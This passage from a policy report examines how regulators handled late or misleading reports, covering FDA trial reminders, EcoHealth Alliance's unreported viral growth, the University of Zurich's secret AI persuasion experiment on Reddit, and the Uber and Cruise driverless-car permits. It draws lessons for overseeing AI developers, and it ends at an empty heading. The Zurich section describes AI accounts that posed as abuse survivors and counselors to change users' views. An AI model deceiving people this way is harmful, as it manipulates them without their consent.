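The speed of the response is stronger evidence that the letters worked. Without letters, sponsors took up to 20 months to report results for 39 percent of the overdue trials. With a letter, they reported results for about half in just over three weeks. It is very unlikely that so many sponsors were already about to report when the letter came.

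The FDA missed a good opportunity to measure the effect of its reminders in March 2026, when it sent them to more than 2,200 companies and researchers on the same day. If it had written to a random half first and to the rest three months later, comparing the two groups in June would have shown how many sponsors reported results because of the reminder. A regulator that has to send its letters in batches anyway can run this experiment with almost no extra work.

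### Why most sponsors still have little to fear

The FDA sent about 140 preliminary notices between February 2023 and April 2026, or roughly 45 a year. With some 3,000 trials overdue, each has a one to two percent chance of drawing a letter in a given year. A sponsor that gets one faces a much higher risk of a fine, because the FDA has identified the trial and who is responsible, and is only two steps from imposing a fine of $14,724 a day. The letter doesn't change the risk for other sponsors. Until December 2023 they would not have heard about it, because the FDA published only its formal notices.

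The FDA now also publishes its preliminary notices of noncompliance, as UAEM had asked, and hopes this will encourage other trial sponsors to comply. It might, but readers can also see from the list how few notices there are.

The sequence also gives sponsors no financial reason to report before they hear from the FDA. A sponsor can ignore the deadline, wait years for a preliminary notice, post the results within a month of receiving it and in practice pay nothing. The expected penalty for being late would therefore stay close to zero even if Congress made the daily fine ten times larger. A small automatic charge from the first day after the deadline would probably do more to get results reported on time.

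People disagree about whether sponsors are hiding bad results. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner who announced the reminders, accused companies of suppressing them "far too often". Wicks and Clissold, who write for a blog on FDA law, think most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible for reporting. In some cases the sponsor no longer exists. Sponsors' quick response to letters fits Wicks and Clissold's explanation, but it does not rule out concealment, since a company hiding bad results would also report them if threatened with a large daily fine. If a sponsor is disorganized, a letter will get one trial reported without fixing whatever caused the delay. The FDA has said it is considering whether to alert an institution's leaders when several of its trials are overdue, which seems more likely to prevent further delays.

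An AI regulator would have an advantage over the FDA here, because there are so few frontier developers that it could write to every one that missed a filing. But it should not expect 90 percent of them to comply with every kind of demand. Posting the results of a finished trial takes some staff time and may be embarrassing, while a developer told to withdraw a model could lose much of its revenue.

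### Companies, universities and repeat offenders

Companies report more reliably than universities. In the *Lancet* study, industry sponsors reported 50 percent of their trials on time and other sponsors 34 percent, according to Fierce Biotech's *More than half of clinical trials still hidden from public view*. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, at 31.4 percent. The odds of reporting on time were about three times higher for industry than for universities and other non-government sponsors, after adjusting for other differences. Size mattered more than sector, with odds about 12 times higher for the sponsors with the most registered trials than for those with the fewest. Large companies have departments for regulatory paperwork, and Tidmarsh thinks this explains much of their lead over academic medical centers.

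In one exception, DeVito and colleagues found that overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored them. That could be because companies go bankrupt more often than universities, or because the companies that miss a deadline include those that did so deliberately.

The FDA's early letters did not match this pattern of failure. Of the first 58, 56 percent went to industry and none to federal agencies, according to Pink Sheet's *Clinical Trial Disclosure*. NIH is better placed to deal with universities because they depend on its grants. By February 2023, it had sent 317 letters about possible violations, more than three times as many as the FDA. That April, it refused to approve new research by two investigators who had not reported required results. For companies, the equivalent would be delaying approval of their products, but the FDA told a member of Congress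 that missing results would not stop an approval. UAEM argues that the rules require sponsors to comply before approval.

Some universities improved without any fine. In 2019 UAEM named 27 of 40 leading universities as violating the law. Over the next two years, Columbia went from reporting 16.7 percent of its trials to reporting all of them, and Northwestern went from 30 percent to 100 percent. UAEM credits public pressure, including a lawsuit against the government over missing results. But these are its best examples. Only 17 of the top 40 were fully compliant in 2021, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Should Get Far More Aggressive About Clinical Trial Reporting, Study Says*. If the two counts are comparable, that was only four more than in 2019.

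It is harder to say whether a letter stops a sponsor from failing to report results again. No sponsor appears twice among the FDA's eight formal notices, but so short a list would be unlikely to show repeat offenders even if they were common. Most of the notices went to small companies or individual doctors, who may never run another trial that the law covers. The March 2026 reminders went to over 2,200 recipients about some 3,000 trials, so most recipients probably had only one trial overdue. The FDA says it prioritizes sponsors who frequently break the rules, but it doesn't name any. The preliminary notices and the registry are both public, so a researcher could check whether sponsors who got a letter reported their next trial on time, but nobody seems to have done this yet.

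## A research limit exceeded and reported late: EcoHealth Alliance

EcoHealth Alliance was a New York nonprofit that studied how animal viruses spread to people. In 2016 NIH told it to stop the work and report it if any virus its partners altered under one of its grants grew more than ten times as well as the parent virus. NIH later concluded that one virus probably had grown that much, and that EcoHealth had not reported it at once. In January 2025 HHS barred the organization from federal funding for five years.

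This case involved viruses rather than research participants, but the same federal department handled it, and AI regulators may well want a similar kind of rule. NIH's limit applied to the viruses the researchers were making and could take effect before anyone was hurt, whereas the stopping rule in James Wilson's trial took effect only after a participant had a severe reaction. NIH's limit is therefore the closest precedent for a capability threshold in AI, which is a level of ability (such as helping a novice build a biological weapon) at which a developer must stop or take extra precautions.

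### A limit in place of a review

In May 2014 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, gave EcoHealth a five-year grant to study coronaviruses in bats. Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's president, led the project. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, whose scientists built chimeras, viruses that combine parts of different coronaviruses.

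That October the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. In May 2016 NIAID asked EcoHealth whether its chimeras fell under the pause. EcoHealth replied that the chimeras were very unlikely to be able to cause disease, and offered to stop work and tell NIAID if any grew much better than expected.

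NIAID agreed that the pause did not apply and made the offer a condition of the grant, according to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025). If a chimera's growth exceeded its parent strain's by more than 1 log (a factor of ten), EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with it and send the data to two NIAID officials and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee.

The limit therefore took the place of a closer review. NIAID accepted EcoHealth's prediction of how the viruses would behave, and the limit was a safeguard in case the prediction was wrong. The safety frameworks that AI developers write for themselves work in much the same way.

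NIH staff then mistakenly left the condition out of the May 2017 award notice. They restored it in June 2018 with different terms. EcoHealth now had to compare growth with "wild type strains" and notify NIAID immediately, but the notice no longer required it to stop. Neither version specified how to measure growth. When NIAID renewed the grant in July 2019, it removed the limit because it thought its rules on dangerous pathogens did not cover the newly proposed work.

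### The experiment and the overdue report

In the disputed experiment, the Wuhan scientists infected mice with the bat virus WIV1 and with chimeras built on it. According to NIH, some of the chimeras killed substantially more mice than WIV1 did and showed more than ten times the viral activity. EcoHealth described the experiment in its progress report for the grant's fifth year, which ended in May 2019. The report was due at the end of September 2019, but EcoHealth submitted it on 3 August 2021.

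In an appendix to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), EcoHealth denied that the virus had crossed the limit. It argued that virologists normally measure growth by counting infectious viruses (the viral titer), while this experiment had counted copies of the viral genome, including those from dead and incomplete viruses. It also argued that the chimeras' counts had been higher only early in the experiment, and that there were too few mice to conclude much from the deaths.

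These are reasonable scientific points, but they are a poor excuse for not reporting. The limit was meant to get NIH to take a closer look, so a grantee who was unsure whether a result counted should have reported it and made these arguments then. EcoHealth's progress report had also described one chimera as showing "an increasing viral titer", though EcoHealth later said nobody had measured viral titer.

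EcoHealth also said it had already reported the same experiment in its fourth-year report in April 2018, and that NIH raised no objection when they discussed that report in July. NIH told the auditors that it could not determine whether the two reports described the same experiment. HHS later cited NIH experts who thought two separate experiments were more likely.

If EcoHealth was right, NIH's conduct looks worse, because it would have had the result for three years without noticing, and the experiment would have taken place in the year when the award notice omitted the limit. But EcoHealth would still have put an urgent result in a routine annual report, which neither NIH nor the auditors accepted as immediate notification.

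The laboratory's notebooks would probably have settled the question. NIH asked for them in November 2021 and again in January 2022. EcoHealth forwarded the requests to Wuhan and never received an answer. It pointed out that NIH had made it stop paying the Wuhan institute 18 months before the first request, and that political tension had since cut off contact between the scientists. HHS replied that a grantee is responsible for its partner's records and that forwarding a letter was not a serious attempt to get them.

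EcoHealth's explanation for the late report was much weaker. It said that NIH's online system had locked it out when the grant was renewed. NIH examined the system's logs and found that EcoHealth had never been locked out and had used the system on 72 different days before submitting the report. In an October 2021 email, Daszak wrote that once NIH had renewed the grant, "we assumed we didn't need to" submit the report. That is easier to believe, and EcoHealth might have had much less trouble later if it had told NIH so from the start.

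NIH was also at fault. HHS policy required it to follow up on a missing report within 30 days of the deadline, but it took almost 22 months. EcoHealth submitted the report 11 days after NIH asked for it.

### Termination, reinstatement and the audit

NIH first sanctioned EcoHealth before seeing the fifth-year report, and for a different reason. On 19 April 2020 it told EcoHealth to stop paying the Wuhan institute while NIH reviewed allegations that the institute had released the virus that causes COVID-19. Five days later it terminated the whole grant "for convenience". Anthony Fauci and Lawrence Tabak, then senior NIH officials, testified that President Trump's chief of staff had instructed NIH to do this, according to the House Oversight Committee's *New Select Subcommittee Report Recommends EcoHealth Alliance President Debarred and Criminally Investigated*. NIH's head of grant compliance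 testified that he had not known of any problem with EcoHealth before the White House intervened.

EcoHealth appealed the termination, and 77 Nobel laureates protested it. The auditors later found that convenience was not a valid ground for terminating the grant, and that NIH had neither explained how to appeal nor given EcoHealth a chance to respond. In July 2020 NIH reinstated the grant and suspended it in the same letter. To have the suspension lifted, EcoHealth had to, among other things, arrange for outsiders to inspect the Wuhan laboratory and find out whether its staff had possessed the pandemic virus before December 2019. A small American nonprofit had almost no chance of arranging that during the pandemic.

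Meanwhile, NIH kept funding EcoHealth's other work. In June and September 2020, it gave EcoHealth two new grants to study viruses in Southeast Asia and Bangladesh, worth $4.2 million over their first two fiscal years. When it awarded the second grant, the progress report on the Wuhan experiment was almost a year overdue.

NIH's later measures fitted the problem better. In January 2022 it attached special conditions to the two newer grants and demanded a corrective action plan. That August it permanently ended the Wuhan institute's part in the original grant and offered to renegotiate the rest. EcoHealth would have to inspect its partners' laboratories every six months and send NIH progress reports twice a year.

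The Inspector General faulted both EcoHealth and NIH in a January 2023 audit. EcoHealth had submitted its report late, could not produce its partner's records and had charged NIH $89,171 in costs that the rules did not allow. NIH had failed to follow up on the late report and had never defined "immediate notification". The auditors did not judge whether the virus had exceeded the limit.

EcoHealth repaid the money but disputed some of the items. It said the audit showed that it had complied with federal rules 99 percent of the time. That figure compares the disallowed costs with the full $8 million in grants, but the auditors checked only $2.6 million of transactions, so the error rate in those transactions was closer to 3 percent. NIH agreed to define immediate notification more than six years after it first set the limit.

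The auditors suggested that NIH consider referring the Wuhan institute, but not EcoHealth, for debarment. HHS debarred the institute for ten years in September 2023, after it failed to respond to the charges. By then, NIH had decided to let EcoHealth continue. It reinstated the original grant in 2023, partly because Daszak said he had untested virus samples and sequences, according to the House Oversight Committee. The case seemed to have ended as OHRP cases usually do, with corrective action and a return to work.

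### Suspension and debarment

In May 2024 a House subcommittee on the pandemic questioned Daszak in public, and Republicans and Democrats both criticized his conduct. On 15 May HHS suspended EcoHealth from all federal funding and proposed to debar it. Six days later HHS opened a case against Daszak personally, according to its *Action Referral Memorandum for the Debarment of Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025). EcoHealth said it strongly disagreed and would contest the decision.

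An HHS official decides whether to debar an organization, and OHRP can only recommend it. Because debarment is meant to protect the government and not to punish, the official must ask whether the organization can be trusted with federal money now. HHS said it debarred Daszak to protect the government's "business interests", as quoted in the House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025).

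When HHS suspended EcoHealth in May 2024, most of the evidence was more than two years old. NIH already knew about the late report, the unreported result and the missing notebooks by January 2022. The main evidence added later was the analysis of the computer logs and the testimony to Congress. NIH did not formally recommend that HHS consider debarring EcoHealth until October 2024.

EcoHealth sent a defence in July 2024 and proposed a settlement in September. The HHS official found the proposal vague about what EcoHealth would change and inconsistent with the evidence. On 2 January 2025 EcoHealth's board voted to dismiss Daszak. EcoHealth also promised to appoint an independent monitor, to collect its partners' reports a month before its own deadlines, and to stop all work on recombinant viruses such as the chimeras. It argued that NIH had already relaxed some of the special conditions and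 that this suggested its compliance had improved.

On 17 January HHS debarred EcoHealth and Daszak for five years, when the normal maximum is three. EcoHealth's five years were counted from its suspension in May 2024. The official wrote that EcoHealth's "changes came too late, so I do not believe in their authenticity".

This reasoning is open to question, because discounting reforms made under threat gives organizations less reason to make them. Duke and Johns Hopkins also made their biggest changes only after a shutdown, and both soon got their assurances back. But EcoHealth took almost eight months after its suspension to replace its president, and in January 2025 it was still saying that the computer system had locked it out. An official deciding whether to trust its future reports could fairly hold that against it.

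EcoHealth depended heavily on government money and closed in April 2025. That month Daszak and some former colleagues started a new nonprofit, Nature.Health.Global. Its employees have since published research, according to *Once Praised by Nobel Laureates, EcoHealth*, an article hostile to Daszak in the newsletter The Disinformation Chronicle.

In August 2026 David Morens, a former NIAID adviser, pleaded guilty to conspiring to evade public-records laws in communications about coronavirus grants. Court filings reportedly name Daszak as a co-conspirator and state that the two agreed to use Morens's private email because they expected records requests. Prosecutors have not charged Daszak. Some of the communications concerned the grant that NIH terminated in 2020, so if the filings are right, the two responded to that first sanction partly by hiding discussion of it from the public record.

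### Why the limit did not work

Enforcing the limit required the Wuhan scientists to measure viral growth, EcoHealth to recognize what the measurements meant and pass them on, and NIH to read what it received. EcoHealth met the Wuhan staff in person at least 20 times between 2014 and 2019, but the subcommittee's Democrats concluded that it had not adequately monitored how the viruses grew. EcoHealth also did not hold the original data.

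Requiring researchers to report only when they exceed a limit also leaves an overseer who hears nothing unable to tell whether they stayed below it or crossed it and kept quiet. NIH could have required EcoHealth to send the growth measurements at fixed intervals, whatever they showed, and automatically stopped payments when a set was missing. An AI regulator could do the same with a developer's test results.

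The argument over genome copies would also have an equivalent in AI. A developer whose model exceeded a threshold could say that the test measured the wrong thing, that only an early version of the model had scored so high, or that there had been too few trials. A regulator can prevent most of these disputes by specifying, before training starts, the test, the number of attempts and the model to compare against. It should also require the developer to report the result before disputing it.

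NIH cut off the Wuhan institute's money in April 2020 but didn't ask for the notebooks until November 2021, when it had nothing left to withhold. It might not have obtained them anyway, since the auditors found that the institute had stopped cooperating after the pandemic began. But a regulator that plans to halt an AI developer's work should get the training logs first, while the developer still has something to lose by refusing.

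### Whether so late a sanction can deter

EcoHealth cannot repeat the violation because it no longer exists. Daszak cannot receive federal money for five years, but he can still do research with private or foreign funding, and EcoHealth's debarment does not in itself bar its other scientists. There is little sign that the sanction changed how anyone involved thinks about reporting limits.

The suspension may also have come after the danger had passed. HHS's decision does not cite any experiment after 2019 that crossed a limit. NIH had ended the Wuhan work and imposed closer supervision well before the suspension, so those milder measures may already have prevented a repeat. But EcoHealth still had three NIH grants for work on viruses and emerging diseases in May 2024, and HHS had good reason to doubt what EcoHealth would tell it about them.

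The five-year ban probably deters other grantees less than its length would suggest. Five years passed between the end of the grant's fifth year and the suspension, during which EcoHealth won new grants. A manager deciding whether to report an awkward result might expect to have changed jobs before any penalty arrived. Other grantees also had reason to think they would never attract so much attention, because NIH asked for the overdue report only after the pandemic had made this one of the most closely watched grants in the country.

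Politics also obscured the reason for the sanction. John Kennedy, a Republican senator, welcomed it, saying "we now have justice", and tied Daszak's work to the origin of the pandemic (Senator Kennedy's office's *Kennedy welcomes debarment of doctor who facilitated gain-of-function research in Wuhan*). But NIH had told the auditors that it did not believe the disputed research was associated with the virus that causes COVID-19. Other researchers could reasonably conclude that EcoHealth lost its funding because it had worked with Wuhan, and that a grantee with less notorious partners could miss the same deadline without being punished.

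The evidence against EcoHealth was sound enough to support a sanction, but HHS would probably never have imposed one as severe as debarment without the political fight. Even the subcommittee's Democrats, who rejected the claim that EcoHealth had caused the pandemic, doubted its account of the late report and thought it had arguably exceeded the growth limit.

A much smaller sanction in October 2019 would probably have achieved more. If NIH had withheld the next payment until it received the overdue report, EcoHealth would have lost very little, and NIH would have seen the result almost two years earlier. The Wuhan institute was still cooperating with EcoHealth that autumn, so NIH might have got the notebooks as well.

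## A warning after an unapproved change: the University of Zurich's AI persuasion experiment on Reddit

A group of researchers secretly tested AI on users of a forum on Reddit, the American discussion site. An ethics committee at the University of Zurich had reviewed their plans in 2024, but it could only give advice. It had nothing to withhold from them, whereas NIH could have withheld EcoHealth's next payment. The researchers dropped their plans to publish the results in April 2025, after the forum's moderators had made the experiment public and Reddit had threatened legal action.

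### The experiment

People on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which has almost four million users, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta". The forum bans undisclosed AI-generated comments. The researchers' AI accounts posted 1,783 comments there between November 2024 and March 2025 and earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

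The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the method. The researchers randomly assigned each new post to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, language models saw only the post. In the personalized treatment, another model first read up to 100 of the user's earlier posts and comments and guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The third treatment used a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the models drafted 16 replies, and an AI judge picked one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

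These checks let through many comments written under false identities. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and another to be a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Others posed as a trauma counselor, a domestic violence shelter worker and a former surrogate mother. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43 percent claimed a personal identity or experience. The researchers who ran the experiment also falsely wrote, in their instructions to the software that guessed users' traits, that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

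According to the draft, personalized replies earned a delta 18 percent of the time, generic ones 17 percent and those from the forum-trained model 9 percent, compared with about 3 percent for human commenters. These figures leave out more than half of the 1,061 posts the researchers had replied to by then, because users had deleted them. Dividing all 137 deltas by all 1,783 comments gives a cruder rate of about 8 percent, still well above the human rate.

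### What the committee reviewed and what it could require

In April 2024 the ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed a project on whether AI could reduce polarization in political debate. Only one of the project's four studies involved chatbots in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging", according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), and gave the researchers three pieces of advice:

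- They should justify their approach better.
- They should inform participants as much as possible.
- They should comply fully with the platform's rules.

The researchers did not tell users about the experiment while it was running, and they knowingly broke the forum's rule on AI comments. The university later said that the committee's recommendations were not legally binding and that the researchers were responsible for their own project. The researchers, however, wrote in their draft that the committee had "approved" the study, and they gave the moderators an approval number. An American IRB can require changes as a condition of approval, but the Zurich researchers could ignore the committee's advice and still present its opinion as permission.

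The review was probably only advisory because of a gap in Swiss law. The University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the faculty's guide for applicants, explains that the national Human Research Act covers research into human diseases and the structure and function of the body. A project's aim determines whether the Act applies, regardless of its methods. An experiment on political persuasion has neither aim, so it was left to the faculty committee. The committee's own rules, the *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), cover social research with people.

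The researchers also changed the design, according to a public post by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, *META*, 2025). The moderators wrote that the committee had originally authorized "values based arguments", and that the researchers switched during the experiment to "personalized and fine-tuned arguments" without consulting the committee. The university's statements to the press that month did not mention this change, so the claim rests mainly on the moderators, who had corresponded with both the researchers and the committee.

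The researchers probably had time to ask for approval. The Decoder reported that their preregistration, a plan that scientists normally file before collecting data, included instructions to use personal information to make arguments more persuasive. If they filed it at the usual time, they had decided to personalize the arguments before they posted the first comment.

The researchers may have thought they didn't need to ask for approval of the change. They had told the moderators about a provision that lets researchers apply for a group of studies before settling the details of each. The moderators thought this invited abuse, and they had a point, because it is hard to say when researchers have exceeded an approval that never specified what they would do. An AI regulator that approves several training runs on one application would have the same difficulty, unless it lists the changes that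 require a new review.

Even a stricter review in 2024 might have missed the worst comments. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst said she would have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing that let participants withdraw their data, but admitted she might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist or a victim of abuse. Someone independent would have had to read a sample of the comments during the experiment to catch that.

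### The case for the researchers

The researchers argued that they had to keep users unaware because people in earlier studies knew they were in an experiment, and were often paid for it, so they might not have reacted as they would to a real manipulator. They also described their accounts' output as negligible. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reported their figures of 10 to 15 posts a day, on a forum that averaged 7,000. The university initially agreed with much of this, telling the moderators that the project yielded "important insights" and that the risks, including trauma, were minimal.

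Nobody seems to have measured the harm. It was probably small for most users, since they had come to the forum to argue with strangers. The number of posts does little to excuse the study, because each reply was aimed at a particular person, and some of those people were discussing sexual violence. Hurst thought the invented trauma therapist alone would probably have kept the study from counting as low-risk research. The forum may have suffered more than its users. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, asked in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots.

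The argument from knowledge is better, but later research has weakened it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people debated either an AI or a human without being told which. All the participants had given informed consent, and two ethics bodies had approved the research. The experiments show that researchers can conceal the use of AI from people who have agreed to be studied. They do not fully replace a test on an unsuspecting public, because the participants knew they were in a study.

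The Zurich study was also not especially well designed. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, a commentary from the University of Melbourne, pointed out that it had no controls for other bots, trolls or deleted posts. Personalization hardly helped. The margins of error ran from 13 to 25 percent for personalized replies and from 12 to 23 percent for generic ones, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers could not have known this in advance, and the finding is useful, but to get it they profiled what must have been hundreds of people, using a method that the committee had apparently never reviewed.

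### A private complaint and a public one

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators filed a complaint with the university and asked it to apologize publicly, do what it could to prevent publication, and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future.

The committee replied that it had investigated carefully and the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with online communities before experiments. It also said it had no legal authority to block publication, and the university added that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. As in the SUPPORT case, the overseer agreed that something had gone wrong but required very little.

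Even the warning may have had little effect. The university later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students worked on the experiment while it ran, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The university has not named anyone, but if the lead researcher was also the principal investigator, the university had warned someone who no longer worked there. Its account was not entirely consistent, since it also told 404 Media that it could not disclose "the department where the research took place", which suggests that it was done at the university.

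The moderators published their account on Saturday 26 April. On Monday Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said Reddit had banned all the accounts involved and was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. By Tuesday the university had told reporters that the researchers had decided not to publish.

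The university said the researchers had decided on their own not to publish. The timing strongly suggests that outside pressure played a part, since a private complaint had not changed their minds in more than a month, but they reversed course within three days of the public one. It is much less clear whether they feared embarrassment or a lawsuit, because Lee's threat came only a day before the news that they would not publish. They had first defended the experiment as too important to give up for the sake of a forum's rules, but later offered a "full and deeply felt apology".

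### What the bans and the exposure achieved

Reddit's final bans barely affected the researchers, who already had their data, but its earlier bans had more effect. Within two weeks, Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of the researchers' 34 original accounts, hiding their posts from other users. Nobody else interfered with the experiment while it was running, and Reddit did so without knowing about it. The researchers carried on with the remaining 13 accounts. A spokesperson told Research Live that Reddit had since refined its automated detection (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

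A platform can act this quickly because it controls something the rule-breaker needs and does not have to prove anything at a hearing. Companies that rent out computing power have similar control over any AI developer that depends on them. But a platform protects its own interests. Reddit had a commercial reason to object to hidden bots and might have been less eager to act if the experiment had harmed only people outside the site.

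Dropping the paper was a loss for the academics, whose careers depend on publishing. The moderators had asked them not to publish partly to deter other researchers, arguing that publication would encourage more intrusions on online communities. But the results did not stay secret, because news sites had already reported the persuasion rates and Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft after public access to it ended. Reddit also let the moderators release an archive of the AI comments, which allowed Jaidka and Ahmed to study them. The same sanction would have little effect on an AI company, which can use what it learns from an unauthorized experiment without publishing.

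The exposure also did not include the researchers' names. They asked to remain anonymous because they feared reprisals, and the moderators agreed to remove comments speculating about who they were. This was decent of the moderators, given the anger on the forum, but it means that a future employer or ethics committee may never learn that these researchers ran the experiment, and outsiders cannot check whether they have done anything similar since. James Wilson, by contrast, was publicly associated with his trial for the rest of his career.

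In April 2025 the university said it would investigate the incident and review how it assesses such projects. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned that profiling users might have broken the law, but when Swissinfo asked, she had not opened a formal investigation because she first had to work out whether the university or the individuals were responsible. Neither seems to have published any findings since, and no lawsuit by Reddit is publicly known. The university also promised stricter review, but nothing it announced that spring would make the committee's advice binding.

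It is hard to tell whether the scandal deterred anyone else. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (July 2026) describes another experiment on Reddit users who had not consented. Automated accounts, some of which claimed to be human, gave them awards for their posts. The deception was much milder than in the Zurich study, and the experiment may have predated the scandal. But the researchers still published it more than a year after the scandal, and they planned to inform participants only through a general post on Reddit after publication.

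## Earlier sanctions on AI companies: revoked driverless-car permits and deleted models

California could force Uber and Cruise to stop running self-driving cars on its roads because they needed the state's permission to do so, whereas the ethics committee in Zurich could only give advice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has ordered several companies to destroy models built from data they had obtained or used unlawfully. These orders are the closest precedent for dealing with a model that a developer should not have trained.

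### Uber leaves for Arizona

On 14 December 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told it that day that it needed a permit, according to Reuters' *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Uber refused to apply, arguing that the rules did not cover its cars because they were "not ready" to drive without a person monitoring them, according to CapRadio's *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations* (2016). The permit cost only $150, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Uber Halts San Francisco Driverless Cars As DMV Revokes Test Fleet Registration*, but permit holders also had to report crashes and how often a human took over from the software, which Uber may have wanted to avoid.

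*State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles* (Reed, 2016) reports that Uber defied the DMV for a week. On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars, saying it should not have issued them because nobody had marked the cars as test vehicles. Uber stopped testing the same day. The DMV could act without settling what counts as self-driving, because no car can use public roads without a registration. A similar power would be useful against AI developers, who will often be able to argue that a model falls just outside a legal definition.

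The DMV invited Uber to apply for a permit, but Uber said it was looking at "where we can redeploy these cars". It sent them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them and the state required no special permit. Uber got a California permit in March 2017, so the sanction worked within California. But it kept testing in Arizona, and in March 2018 one of its cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. It also faulted Uber's safety management and Arizona's lack of oversight.

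California's rules might not have saved Herzberg, because the state also allowed testing with a safety driver, and a permit would not have made that driver watch the road. Even so, the sanction had led the company to move its cars to Arizona, which required less information about them, and people there bore the risk.

A frontier developer barred from training in one country could rent computing power in another and sell the finished model to the same customers. A ban on training is therefore weak if only one jurisdiction imposes it. A ban on selling is harder to escape because the customers stay where they are. Uber lost little by leaving San Francisco because it was still testing its cars and had almost no self-driving business there.

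### Cruise leaves out the dragging

Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), had the permits it needed, but regulators sanctioned it over what it told them after a crash.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

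Cruise phoned the state's utilities commission, which licenses passenger services, the next day. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), the caller said that the car had stopped on impact and contacted Cruise's remote staff, but did not mention the dragging. The commission asked for video on 5 October. Six days later, the DMV told the commission's staff that it was trying to get a longer video of the crash. Cruise sent the commission the full video on 19 October.

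The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, got the video much sooner. Cruise employees tried to play it for NHTSA on 3 October, but technical problems cut off the part that showed the dragging, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. They sent a complete copy that day. But Cruise's written report that afternoon and its follow-up report on 11 October both left out the dragging. Cruise corrected the account on 3 November.

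Cruise had handed over the video, so it can hardly have expected to hide the dragging from NHTSA for good. But an agency that handles many crashes has to rely on written summaries. An AI developer could similarly give a regulator thousands of pages of test logs and leave the worst result out of the summary. The regulator should treat that omission as a violation even if the result is in the logs.

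On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service, with immediate effect and no end date. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave as the main reasons that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver, but soon paused all its operations in the United States anyway.

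The fines came much later.

| Who imposed it | Date | Fine | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | Collision reports to state and federal regulators |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | A corrective action plan, and regular reports and meetings for two years |
| Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 | Admission of filing a false report, a compliance program, and possible prosecution if Cruise broke the agreement within three years |

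Cruise first offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000. The commission asked why Cruise should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full account, and Cruise agreed to pay that amount, $112,500 in total. Claims Journal (2024) described this as the maximum. The commission's earlier ruling had also mentioned fines of up to $100,000 per offence, which could have totalled $1.5 million over 15 days, but that provision applies only where the law sets no other penalty. The commission also rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist (2024).

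The reporting duties in NHTSA's *Consent Order* were probably more useful than its fine. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report where and how far its cars had driven, what software it had changed and which traffic laws the cars had broken. It also had to name the safety results that would lead it to expand or cut back its service. Cruise had also reviewed its old crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. A regulator that finds that a developer filed one misleading report should ask for the same kind of review, because it may reveal others.

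### The fines compared with the suspension

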